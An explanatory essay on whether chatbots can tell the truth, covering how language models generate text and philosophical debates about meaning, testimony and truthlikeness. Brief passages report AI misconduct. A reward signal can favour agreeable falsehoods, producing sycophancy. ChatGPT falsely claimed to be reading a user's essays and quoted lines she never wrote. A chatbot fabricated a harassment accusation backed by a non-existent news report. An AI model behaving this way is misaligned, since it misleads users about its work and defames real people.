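# Can AI Systems Tell the Truth? Truth, Testimony and the Language Used to Describe Chatbots

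## What the question asks, and how a chatbot produces a sentence

A chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or speaks. The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on a language model, which is a program that engineers have trained to predict the next piece of text. It generates text by making this prediction repeatedly. People now ask chatbots factual questions much as they would ask a reference librarian, and many of the replies are true. Philosophers disagree about how to describe this. Some hold that a chatbot can tell a person the truth, while others hold that it only outputs true sentences, or that its output merely resembles truth.

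A simple example shows most of the disagreement over whether chatbots can tell the truth. A user types "What is the capital of Spain?" and the chatbot replies, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." The reply is correct, but people disagree about what happened between the question and the reply, and about whether to call it "telling the truth."

### How the reply comes about

The program first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before they train the model (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). According to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), the list usually has 50,000 to 200,000 entries. The model converts each token into a long row of numbers and passes the rows through many layers of arithmetic, which adjust each row based on the tokens around it. The model then produces one score for every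 token on the list.

A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so every token gets a probability above zero and the probabilities add up to 1. The difference between two scores determines the ratio of their probabilities. If the score for "Madrid" exceeds the score for "Barcelona" by 5.3, "Madrid" is about 200 times as probable.

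The table shows a possible result for the first token of the reply. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Possible first token | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | How the reply might go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 0.80 | 0.956 | Madrid is the capital of Spain. |
| The | 0.17 | 0.043 | The capital of Spain is Madrid. |
| Spain | 0.02 | 0.0006 | Spain's capital is Madrid. |
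| Barcelona | 0.004 | 0.00002 | Barcelona is the capital of Spain. |
| All other tokens together | 0.006 | under 0.0001 | (various) |

The 0.80 beside "Madrid" is the probability that "Madrid" is the next token, not 80 per cent confidence that Madrid is the capital. "The" and "Spain" take up another 0.19 between them, and both would probably lead to Madrid as well. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains that a next-token probability estimates how often a token follows a given context, and is not a degree of belief in a proposition. High probability means "typical, not correct". *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of "The capital of Germany is", after which a model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" one smaller still. Bonn and Paris are both wrong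 today, but Bonn presumably ranks higher because it was the capital of West Germany for some forty years and is common as an answer in older texts.

The program then picks a token. It could always take the most probable one, but this tends to produce flat text that repeats itself, so most systems draw at random. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart that lands anywhere on a line, where each token has a stretch as long as its probability. With the invented figures, the dart would hit "Barcelona" about once in 250 throws.

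Two adjustments make such hits rarer. The first divides every score by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature below 1 enlarges the big stretches and shrinks the small ones, as the third column of the table shows. The second keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.95. Here it would keep "Madrid" and "The" and discard "Barcelona". Developers discard the least probable tokens because, if implausible tokens hold 3 per cent of the probability at each step, a reply of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake.

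Once the program has drawn "Madrid", it adds the token to the text and runs the calculation again to get "is", then "the", and so on until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of the full sentence is the product of the probabilities at each step. This basic process has no separate step for checking whether the finished sentence is true.

The scores come from training. Engineers run the model over trillions of tokens of existing text. At each position the model produces probabilities for the next token, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the next token is "Madrid" and the model gave it a probability of 0.80, the penalty is about 0.22. If the model gave it only 0.004, the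 penalty is about 5.5. If the text had "Barcelona" in the same place, the same rule would adjust the parameters to make "Barcelona" more probable. The model gives "Madrid" a higher probability because so many people have written that it is the capital, and most of them wrote that because it is true.

Aboulalaâ therefore observes that no term in this training objective refers to the world, which seems right for the prediction stage. Aboulalaâ also claims that nothing in the model represents whether a statement is correct. This does not follow so easily, because a program trained only to predict text might come to encode which statements are true if doing so improved its predictions. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) doubt that models have any concept of truth, but they report an ongoing debate over whether models form some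 implicit picture of the world.

A model trained only to predict text might continue "What is the capital of Spain?" with "What is the capital of Portugal?", as a quiz sheet would. Later training, called post-training, turns this text predictor into a chatbot. Barolo describes its main parts. Developers first train the model on example dialogues that pair requests with suitable replies. An early system, InstructGPT, used roughly 13,000 examples written by people, and newer systems often use millions, many of them machine-made. Next, human raters compare replies to the same request, and developers train a second program to predict the raters' preferences so that it can score new replies. Developers also train current models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, and reward correct answers. Methods differ between companies. Anthropic has written a long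 document about how Claude should behave, which it calls a constitution, and uses it at several stages of training. Claude generates some of the training data from this document.

Training on scores has a simple mathematical form in Aboulalaâ's account. The ideal result gives each reply a new probability proportional to

old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β is a constant that limits how far the model may drift from its starting point. Suppose that the model begins by producing the Madrid reply 200 times as often as the Barcelona reply, and that the Madrid reply earns a reward higher by 2β. The odds grow by a factor of *e*², about 7.4, to nearly 1,500 to 1. So correctness can enter here, through the raters' judgement or an answer key, in a way that it did not during plain prediction. But the formula works on whatever the reward happens to measure. If raters like an agreeable falsehood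 better than an unwelcome truth, the same multiplication favours the falsehood, and Barolo lists a tendency to agree with users among the known side effects.

Current chatbots also have tools. Barolo's example is a question about today's weather in Vienna, which old text cannot answer. The model generates a short piece of structured text that names a function and a place. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text from which the model generates its reply. Web search works similarly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in October 2024 as an improvement on the program's earlier web search, and opened it to people without an account in February 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024). According to OpenAI's help page, the program may also search without being asked when a question would benefit from current information. In OpenAI's version for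 developers, a model can refine its searches as results come in, and the reply includes citations.

A question about Spain's capital hardly needs a search, so the Madrid sentence may well come from the parameters alone. If the program does fetch a page, it still produces the reply token by token, but the probabilities then also depend on the text of that page, which a person or an institution published, perhaps the same day.

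### A true sentence, a truthful speaker and an act of telling

According to the correspondence theory of truth, a sentence is true if it corresponds to a fact and false if it doesn't. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is therefore true because of how Spain arranges its government, regardless of who or what produced the sentence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* traces the idea to Aristotle and its modern form to Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century. The theory has rivals, some of which define truth by coherence among beliefs, but they are unlikely to disagree with it about Madrid. The entry also points out that a truth does not need anyone to assert or believe it, which matters a good deal for chatbots. For example, someone may believe that a baby will be a boy or a girl without believing either one in particular. If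 the baby turns out to be a girl, then "it will be a girl" was true, though nobody had asserted or believed it.

Truthfulness, unlike truth, is a quality of speakers. Speakers are truthful when they say what they believe and take care that it is true. Suppose a boy thinks that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and, wanting his sister to fail a test, tells her that it is Madrid. He has lied, even though his sentence is true. Floridi and colleagues allow for this case, in which a liar says something true by accident. Conversely, an honest traveller who relies on an old guidebook can be truthful but wrong. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a language model cannot lie in the ordinary sense, because lying requires some grasp of true and false and an intention to deceive. If they are right that a model lacks this grasp, it cannot be truthful in the ordinary sense either, even if it produces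 many true sentences.

A speaker tells a hearer something by putting a sentence forward as true, and the hearer can then take the speaker's word for it. An honest actor who speaks a true line about Madrid on stage isn't telling anyone anything, because the actor isn't putting the line forward as true.

Some familiar cases show that these things can occur separately. A parrot that has learned to say "Madrid is the capital of Spain" utters a true sentence, but it believes nothing about Spain and would keep saying the same words if the Spanish government moved to Seville. A thermometer has no beliefs either, and it produces only a number on an agreed scale, but people can learn from it because the number rises and falls with the temperature. A stopped clock shows the right time twice a day, and someone who looks at it then gets a true belief by luck. A witness in court, by contrast, understands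 her sentence, believes it and puts it forward as true, though she may be mistaken. The court can ask how she knows and punish her if she lied.

A chatbot resembles both a parrot and a stopped clock in some ways, but matches neither. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots", and the words do come from patterns in what other people wrote. But if Spain had moved its capital to Seville a century ago, those texts would be different, and so would the chatbot's reply. A parrot's words don't depend on the facts in this way. The chatbot's dependence on the facts runs through the texts, though. Floridi and colleagues remark that a model trained solely on astrological writing would produce astrologically plausible answers, and *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) gives the more general caution that output reflects the training data and the training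 process, and not necessarily reality. If Spain moved its capital tomorrow, a model without search would go on producing "Madrid", much as a stopped clock goes on showing the same time.

### Five questions

Whether the chatbot told the user the truth about Madrid turns on at least five separate matters.

1. Does the sentence mean anything? If the letters on the screen are not about Spain at all, they are neither true nor false.
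2. Does anyone assert it? Assertion is the act of putting a sentence forward as true, and the candidates are the chatbot, the company that runs it, and nobody.
3. Does its producer respond to fact? This asks whether the output would have been different if the capital had been different.
4. May a hearer take its word? Philosophers call it testimony when one person tells another something so that the other can come to know it by taking the speaker's word. Reading a thermometer is a different way of learning.
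5. Does it disclose anything? The question comes from followers of Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who read *alētheia*, the Greek word for truth, as things coming out of hiddenness, and who connected truth with beings to whom a world is open.

A person can consistently answer yes to some of these questions and no to others. Someone may say yes to the first because they think the habits of English speakers settle what "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means wherever it appears. They may say no to the second because they think only a speaker with beliefs can assert, and yes to the third because a chatbot with web search would probably soon output "Seville" if the capital moved there. On the fourth, they would rely on the chatbot as they would on a good thermometer, without taking its word for anything.

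A lawyer might divide the answers differently. She could hold that the company asserts what its product outputs and must answer for it, so a customer may take the company's word, yet doubt that the underlying model responds to anything except text. Some answers constrain others. If the answer to the first question is no, there is nothing for anyone to assert and no word for a hearer to take. The third question is more independent, since a thermometer responds to fact without asserting anything, and a careless gossip asserts a great deal with little regard for fact. A follower of Heidegger could answer yes to the first four questions and still say no to the fifth, because nothing is ever open or hidden to a machine on that view.

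## Whether a chatbot's sentence means anything and can be true

Philosophers call a sentence truth-apt if, unlike a question, it can be true or false. A chatbot's sentence about Madrid is truth-apt only if it means something. Some influential theories of language imply that it doesn't, though most users would find that suggestion odd. According to Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, nearly every major theory of what gives words their meaning has this implication.

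### The argument that the output has no meaning

The best-known version of the argument goes back to Paul Grice, a British philosopher who published an analysis of meaning in 1957. Suppose a guide tells a tourist that Madrid is the capital of Spain. On Grice's account, she means this because she intends him to believe it, partly by recognising that she intends him to. If she had only left a map open for him to see, he might have formed the same belief, but she would not have meant anything in this sense. Grice hoped to explain the meanings of words and sentences in terms of what speakers mean by them, an approach known as intentionalism.

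Applied to chatbots, the argument runs as follows:

1. A string of letters is a meaningful sentence only if its producer has a communicative intention, like the guide's.
2. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.
3. Therefore the strings that chatbots output are not meaningful sentences, and they are neither true nor false.

The first premise applies even to single words. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, illustrate this with the sentence "He noticed a weird racket in the closet." English has two words spelled "racket", one for a piece of sports equipment and one for a loud noise. The philosopher David Kaplan held that the speaker's intention determines which one the speaker has used. Saul Kripke held a related view about names: someone who learns a name from others must intend to use it for the same thing they do. If Kaplan and Kripke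 are right and a chatbot has no intentions, then "Madrid" in its output does not refer to the city and may not even be a word.

Stone and Stojnić support the second premise by pointing to post-training. The program that predicts raters' preferences scores texts, and it may give higher scores to certain words whatever they express. Nothing guarantees that it will consistently give higher scores to texts that convey one particular proposition. It has also learned from the ratings of many paid workers, whereas Grice's guide aims to change the mind of one tourist. Finally, people who form an intention commit themselves to something and stop considering some of the alternatives, but it is unclear whether a system that searches for high-scoring text commits itself to anything.

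The developers' intentions can fill the gap for simpler systems, but not for chatbots. The automatically generated text in a bank's form letter or on a railway station's display board means what it does because people designed the system to put certain information into certain words. Anthropic's developers designed Claude without choosing the content of its replies, so nobody there decided that it should answer a particular user with a sentence about Madrid.

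Mallory's second version of the argument relies on conventions. Words mean what they do by convention, and on this version speech is meaningful because speakers follow those conventions. David Lewis, who wrote the standard account of convention in 1969, held that people follow a convention only where they could have done otherwise, which is why driving on the left is a convention and a heartbeat is not. A program does what its programming makes it do, so it follows no conventions. This holds even if a chatbot draws its tokens at random and could therefore have output "Barcelona", because a die could also have landed differently and nobody thinks that a die follows conventions.

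Stone and Stojnić restate the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if communicative intentions lie behind it, and chatbots have no communicative intentions. Philosophers disagree about which to reject.

### Stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues denied that a language model's output is meaningful. They described the model as a system that stitches word forms together according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper was about the costs and risks of ever larger models, and it appeared more than a year before ChatGPT.

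They also explained why the output seems meaningful anyway. People who know a language cannot help interpreting its words, and they assume that somebody meant something by them. In the passage that Stone and Stojnić quote, Bender and her colleagues conclude that if one side of an exchange has no meaning, the other side's understanding is an illusion. The large improvement in chatbots since 2021 doesn't refute this argument, because it concerns whether anyone means something by the words, not how good the words are.

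Stone and Stojnić object that the same reasoning would make much human speech meaningless. They imagine a doctor who wants a patient, Mary, to have her medicine at six. He looks at his watch, which shows four, points to Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives the medicine to Jane at seven. The doctor never intended to say that Jane should have medicine at seven, yet the nurse can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. Neither would accept that the instructions were meaningless and that the nurse was under an illusion.

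An intentionalist can reply that the doctor did intend to say something in English. He failed to say what he intended, but within a practice in which people usually succeed, so the example does not show that there could be meaning with no intentions anywhere. This seems right, but the intentionalist now requires only that there be intentions somewhere in the practice that gives the words their meaning, not an intention behind each sentence. A chatbot's sentence about Madrid can meet this weaker requirement, because millions of people have used those words with the usual intentions.

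### Meaning without a speaker's intention

Stone and Stojnić reject the claim that output needs communicative intentions to be meaningful. They argue that the right theory of human language already covers chatbots. They mean the theory they have defended in earlier work, not the mainstream one that descends from Grice and Kaplan.

Their argument starts with what makes something a word. A gust of wind that happens to sound like "Spain" has not produced a word. They argue that intention cannot explain the difference between such a sound and a word, because people often produce words they did not intend. Psychologists describe how a speaker starts from a concept, which activates an entry in a mental dictionary and, more weakly, related entries. The speaker's mind selects the most active entry, and later stages work out its grammar and sound. Occasionally it selects the wrong entry, and a speaker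 who means to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat". She used the word "bat" without intending to. So the entry that the speaker's mind selected determines the word. Two people use the same word if their entries go back, through a chain of speakers, to the same original coining.

Something similar happens in a language model. Each occurrence of "racket" gets its own row of numbers, which depends on the surrounding text. During training, the rows for occurrences near "tennis" and "serve" move in one direction, and those near "din" and "banging" move in another, because this improves its predictions. The model ends up with something like two entries for "racket", and both trace back through the training texts to the people who used the words.

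This step has less evidence behind it than the rest of the argument. To support the claim that models encode separate word senses, Stone and Stojnić cite two studies of BERT, from 2019 and 2021. BERT is an early model that fills in missing words and is not a chatbot. They also admit that it is hard to work out what a model has selected. Still, current chatbots probably distinguish word senses at least as well as BERT did.

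A word keeps its conventional meaning whatever the speaker had in mind. If a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but slips and says "Rats belong to the family Felidae," her statement is false and she loses the point, because "rats" still means rats. Stone and Stojnić add that a producer need not follow the conventions deliberately, as long as its output accords with them, just as a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to obey the rules.

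Words such as "she" and "that" are a harder case, because they refer to different things on different occasions and most philosophers think the speaker's intention determines which. Stone and Stojnić answer with an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers find this sentence defective because they match "her" with Reagan, who occupies the same grammatical position in the first half, even though the speaker obviously meant Thatcher. If intentions determined what pronouns refer to, "her" should refer to Thatcher without trouble, so rules of language seem to be at work. This theory of pronouns is controversial, but the Madrid sentence doesn't depend on it because it contains no pronouns.

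On this view, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true when a chatbot outputs it, and "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" would be false. The view does not imply that the chatbot itself means anything by the sentence, believes it, or has a mind.

Accepting that a chatbot's sentences have meaning also makes sense of the common criticism that chatbots say false things. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of an exchange in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays for a literary agent. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it was reading every word, and it quoted lines she had never written. It had not retrieved the essays. As Stone and Stojnić observe, anyone who calls these replies false has already accepted that they mean something. It is possible to describe the replies instead as strings that tend to give readers wrong ideas,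 but this is clumsy and omits the particular fault in ChatGPT's reply, which is that its words meant it was reading the essays when it was not.

### Cappelen and Dever's externalism

Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history and other people's knowledge. Hilary Putnam, a founder of this view, admitted he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell them apart.

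Both sides of the debate over chatbots have used externalism. Mallory describes an externalist argument against meaning: words refer only if their users stand in the right causal chains or social relations, and chatbots do not. He notes that externalists seldom explain what the right chains are, or why a program trained on a huge amount of human writing is not connected to the chains behind that writing. Kaplan held that each new link in the chain requires an intentional repetition of the word, which would explain why chatbots are not connected but makes the argument depend on intentions again.

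Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use externalism to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they argue that theories of meaning have been too anthropocentric because philosophers built them around the only language users they knew. To correct this, they take an externalist theory designed for people, identify a condition that only people could meet, and restate it in more general terms so that other systems might meet it too.

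One of their examples is a program that assesses borrowers and outputs "high risk". One of the conditions they generalise is anchoring, the step that first ties an expression to what it stands for. A person might anchor a name by pointing at something and naming it. A program cannot do this, but its training on the records of past borrowers might anchor "high risk" to people who are in fact likely to default.

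The Madrid sentence requires less than this, because people linked the name "Madrid" to the city long ago. The model's use of the name has to preserve that link. Kripke thought that a speaker preserves it by intending to use the name as others do. If this intention works by keeping later uses of the name consistent with earlier ones, then training a model to reproduce how people use "Madrid" could also preserve the link. If it does, the sentence is about Madrid and is true.

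This approach has two difficulties. First, it starts from the fact that chatbot output appears to have the same content as the corresponding human sentences, which a review of *Making AI Intelligible* in the *Philosophical Quarterly* calls the book's essential premise. Bender and her colleagues accept that it appears this way but call this an illusion. Against them, the method can show how the output could have meaning, but not that it does. Second, someone must decide which features of a theory are merely human. Cappelen and Dever treat the intention to preserve reference as a human way of doing a more general job, while an intentionalist would reply that there is no meaning without that intention. Abstraction does not settle this disagreement.

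Cappelen and Dever go further in their 2025 book, *Going Whole Hog*. They claim that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires, and so they deny that chatbots lack communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić object that the book never explains what such an intention would be in a system whose workings are known. They also think the book's claim is unnecessary, because a sentence can be true regardless of its producer's mental states.

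### Meaning within a game of make-believe

Mallory accepts the argument against meaning and holds that chatbot output is literally meaningless. He thinks the people who read it are playing a game of make-believe rather than suffering from an illusion.

He takes his account of make-believe from the philosopher Kendall Walton. When children declare that the floor is lava, they are supposed to imagine lava and jump between the chairs. In Walton's sense, something is fictional if the players of some game are supposed to imagine it. Objects can serve as props, whose real features determine what the players should imagine. An actor playing Brutus could stab Caesar with a banana, and it would be fictional that Caesar had been stabbed with a dagger. The banana farmer's intentions would not matter, nor would any convention about bananas. Walton applied the same idea to text without an author: if cracks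 in a rock happened to spell out a story about three bears, people could read and enjoy it as a story.

The text on the screen can likewise be a prop without any intention behind it. The user is to imagine that a character has spoken, and this character is not the software, just as Caesar is not the actor. Mallory applies the idea to ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote it, reported that his secretary had watched him build the program but still asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He thought that such programs could induce delusions in normal people. Mallory doubts that the secretary was deluded. Someone who believed that a new form of intelligent life was in the office would presumably worry about switching it off at night. More likely, she was absorbed in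 the game and wanted some privacy, as a theatregoer might cry over a character without believing that anybody has died.

People can also learn real facts from such games. If someone says that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is. Mallory treats the pocket calculator as the simplest machine that works this way. A calculator doesn't know any numerals, but people imagine that it answers their questions, and the marks it displays correspond reliably to the right answers.

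On Mallory's view, the Madrid sentence is true only in the fiction. Fictions can be about real places, as *A Tale of Two Cities* is about the real Paris, so the imagined speaker says something correct about the real Madrid. But outside the fiction the string is neither true nor false, and Mallory denies that fictional truth is a kind of truth. If the user tells a friend, "The chatbot says that Madrid is the capital," this is literally false, because the chatbot said nothing. The friend can ignore the pretence and still get the answer. If the user then says "Madrid is the capital of Spain" in her own voice, her sentence is true in the ordinary way.

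Mallory argues that make-believe is a better explanation than mass delusion, and for many users it probably is. These are the only options if the output is meaningless, but if Stone and Stojnić are right that it has its ordinary meaning, someone who reads it as a sentence about Madrid is neither deluded nor pretending. Mallory also has to say that when a calculator displays 56 for 7 × 8, the marks are literally meaningless and the user imagines an answer. Many people would sooner doubt the theories of meaning that lead to this conclusion than accept that they have been pretending when they use a calculator.

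Mallory supports his view by pointing out that some philosophers treat scientific models as props in games of make-believe. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) objects that if all scientific models and theories are fictional in this sense, little contrast remains between a literal and a fictional speaker.

### Ruyant's version and its condition

Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, first posted as a preprint in 2025, reaches much the same conclusion without the premise about intentions. Ruyant asks what a language model is a model of. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even if someone uses it to navigate Brussels, so what a model represents depends on the norms for its proper use, not on what a particular user does with it. In his view, a language model is properly used to draw conclusions about text. It represents a class of "appropriate" text, and its makers determine what counts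 as appropriate when they select the training data and tune the model.

Ruyant gives three reasons why a language model represents text and not the world directly. Tokens are often fragments of words, which don't stand for parts of anything in the world. The model's makers train it on texts, and they call it a language model, not a model of the world. He concedes that these reasons are debatable, and the one about tokens looks weak, because people can write about Madrid even though the letter "M" doesn't stand for a part of it.

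The Madrid reply therefore represents a text, the sort of answer that would be appropriate in an imagined conversation. The user's imagination links the reply to the city, so the sentence is again true only in the fiction. Ruyant adds that people can turn such fictions into real texts, much as builders turn an engineer's imagined bridge into a real one. A student who copies the Madrid sentence into an essay and hands it in becomes its author, and the student's sentence is then presumably true without qualification.

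When Ruyant extends his argument to image generators and to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, he says it holds only to the extent that developers have not trained the system on direct "worldly" inputs. A model trained on molecular data, for example, does represent molecules. But a file of molecular data is a record that people made with instruments, and so is a photograph, which he does not seem to count as worldly. Many current chatbots learn from images and sound as well as text, and some learn from whether the code they generate runs. It is hard to say whether his conclusion applies to them without a clearer line between records and the world.

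### Whether words must connect to things

Many doubts about chatbot meaning come from the symbol-grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990. The problem is how symbols come to be about things, and not only about other symbols. In 2020, Bender and another linguist, Alexander Koller, applied it to language models in a story that Reynolds (2026) retells in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the messages so well that it tries to impersonate one of them. But it has never seen either island, so Bender and Koller argue that its messages have no connection with the things the two people write about.

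Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, give the objection a mathematical form. They represent a proposition as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. The proposition that Madrid is the capital of Spain is the set of worlds in which it is the capital, and it is true if the actual world belongs to that set. They then compare two routes from a person's question to a set of propositions. On the human route, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the machine route, the person enters a prompt, the model generates output and the person interprets the output. The machine route succeeds for a question *h* if

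P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

which means that every proposition the person gets from the chatbot is also one that the person could have got from the reliable texts. "Madrid is the capital" passes this test and "Barcelona is the capital" fails it. The test does not measure truth itself. If all the reliable texts shared an error, a chatbot could repeat the error and still pass.

The framework also has an arrow from people to the world, which stands for experience. People see cities, handle objects and answer to one another for what they claim. The machine route has no such arrow. In Floridi and colleagues' example, a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, not that Paris is the capital. They conclude that language models get around the symbol-grounding problem rather than solve it, because the models use text that people have already grounded. They extend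 this conclusion to systems with cameras, web search and even robot bodies, arguing that these still process representations and do not experience the world.

The usual reply is that words inherit their reference from earlier speakers. Most people who talk about Madrid have never been there, and a child can ask where Madrid is after hearing the name once. The child's word refers to the city because other people already used it that way. If reference can pass from one speaker to the next like this, perhaps it can pass to a model as well.

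Floridi and colleagues accept much of this reply. They allow that the output may be grounded, "but not by the LLM", and they describe the model as inheriting a structure that it does not possess. This is a strong reason not to credit the model with an understanding of Madrid, but a much weaker reason to deny that its sentence means anything or can be true, since neither requires the sentence itself to understand anything. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, makes a related complaint that disputes over stochastic parrots conflate different dimensions of meaning and agency.

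Floridi and his colleagues say that the user supplies the meaning by interpreting the output. But in their framework a reader has to interpret human writing too, and they still describe human writing as meaningful before anyone reads it. So the difference between an encyclopedia entry about Paris and identical chatbot output is the experience of the people who wrote the entry. Whether that difference matters depends on whether a sentence needs a producer of the right kind, the question on which Stone and Stojnić disagreed with the intentionalists. Suppose a chatbot adds the Madrid sentence to a file that nobody ever opens. Stone and Stojnić would call the sentence true already, while for Floridi and his colleagues it seems to express a proposition only once somebody reads it. When a user is reading the sentence, it is true on both accounts.

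Inheritance cannot explain every case, though. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald describe a test in which GPT-4 had to invent a new name for a historical figure and state facts about the person. It produced "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died by execution. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it before, so there was no reference to inherit. That makes it a harder case than "Madrid", which had referred to the same city for centuries before anyone trained a model. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that GPT-4 must have intended to refer to Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić reply that the facts in the text determine whom the name refers to. If a friend wrote the same text while confusing Robespierre with another revolutionary, Paul Barras, it would still be about Robespierre.

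None of this shows how reliably a chatbot's sentences match the facts. Reynolds grants that the words in a model's output may refer to things, but argues that this gives the system no way to notice a new error. He compares two sources for the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." One is a laboratory with a calibrated instrument, whose logs and later checks could expose a mistake. The other is a model with access only to text, which outputs the figure because similar figures are common in such reports. The sentence means the same thing in both cases and is true under the same conditions, but only the laboratory has measured the lead.

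## What it means to call machine output truth-like

Critics often apply the word "truth-like" to output such as "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", written by a model that has measured nothing. They can mean three different things by it, and each can hold without the others. The sentence looks true, because it gives a definite figure in the right unit, as a laboratory report would. It may be close to the truth, if the sample contains 3.1 mg. And if the developers' answer key gives 3.2 mg, the training program counts the sentence as true and rewards it, whatever the sample contains.

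### Looking true

About a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers generated with it. The staff explained that the answers were often wrong but "typically look like they might be good". *Truth Machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) begins with this episode and quotes OpenAI's warning about "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

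Grammar and detail give a sentence the form of a statement of fact, and a false sentence can have both. "The bridge opened in 1894" and "The bridge opened in 1849" are equally good English. Training on text probably teaches a model the form of a statement more thoroughly than the particulars. The pattern of an academic reference (surname, year, title, journal, page numbers) appears in the training text an enormous number of times, but the details of one obscure article may appear only once or twice. The model can then produce a perfectly formed reference to an article that does not exist. Reynolds describes a reference produced this way as shaped by genre, and adds that it may still be right.

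Tone can also make output seem true. People who are unsure of something often hesitate, and their listeners notice. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that a chatbot's reply often sounds just as assured when the model has little basis for it. A token with a probability of 0.3 looks the same on the screen as one with a probability of 0.99. In one of their examples, ChatGPT included an American law professor in a list of sexual harassers and made the accusation look checked by citing a *Washington Post* report that did not exist.

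Whether a sentence looks true also depends on the reader. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true, but it looks false to someone who thinks the capital is Sydney.

### Being close to the truth

The solar system has eight planets, so someone who says it has nine is wrong, but much less wrong than someone who says nine billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) uses this example to introduce truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, which in philosophy means closeness to the whole truth about some matter. True statements also differ in truthlikeness. "Between seven and nine planets" is closer to the whole truth than "zero or more planets".

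Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, proposed the first definition around 1960. He thought that scientific theories very probably turn out to be false, and he wanted to explain how science could still make progress by replacing one false theory with another. His definition compares the consequences of two theories, meaning all the statements that follow logically from each. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if

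true consequences of B ⊆ true consequences of A, and

false consequences of A ⊆ false consequences of B,

and A has at least one more truth or one fewer falsehood than B. This sounds like common sense, but in 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that the definition can never rank one false theory above another.

Two weather forecasts can illustrate the proof. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Forecast A is "hot, rainy and still", which has one mistake. Forecast B is "cold, dry and still", which has three. A ought to be closer to the truth, but it fails both of Popper's conditions, as shown by the two steps that Oddie and Cevolani (2022) set out for the general case in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*.

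1. A implies the truth "It is rainy", which B does not. A also implies the falsehood "It is still". It therefore implies "It is rainy and still", which is false. B does not imply this, because B says that it is dry. So A has a false consequence that B lacks.
2. B implies the falsehood "It is cold", which A does not. B therefore also implies "If it is still, it is cold". Logicians count a conditional as true whenever its first part is false, so this one is true, because it is windy. A does not imply it, because A says that it is still and hot. So B has a true consequence that A lacks.

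Anyone can build such sentences for any two false theories. Popper was tempted to compare only the true consequences, but a stronger theory has more consequences of every kind, so "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would absurdly be closer to the truth than "There are nine planets". According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper eventually replied that verisimilitude did not need a precise definition.

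Tichý took a different approach, which Graham Oddie later developed. It compares possible states of the weather instead of counting consequences. Three features that can each be present or absent give eight possible states, and each forecast allows some of them. The score of a forecast *A* is

score(*A*) = Σ λ(*w*, *t*) / |R(*A*)|

where R(*A*) is the set of states that the forecast allows, *t* is the actual state, and λ(*w*, *t*) is the share of features on which an allowed state *w* agrees with the actual one. The sum runs over all the allowed states. In other words, the score is the average share of features that are right. *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* (2018) shows that a measure built on Popper's idea of balancing true against false information ranks all statements in the same order, once it also counts information that a statement only partly supports.

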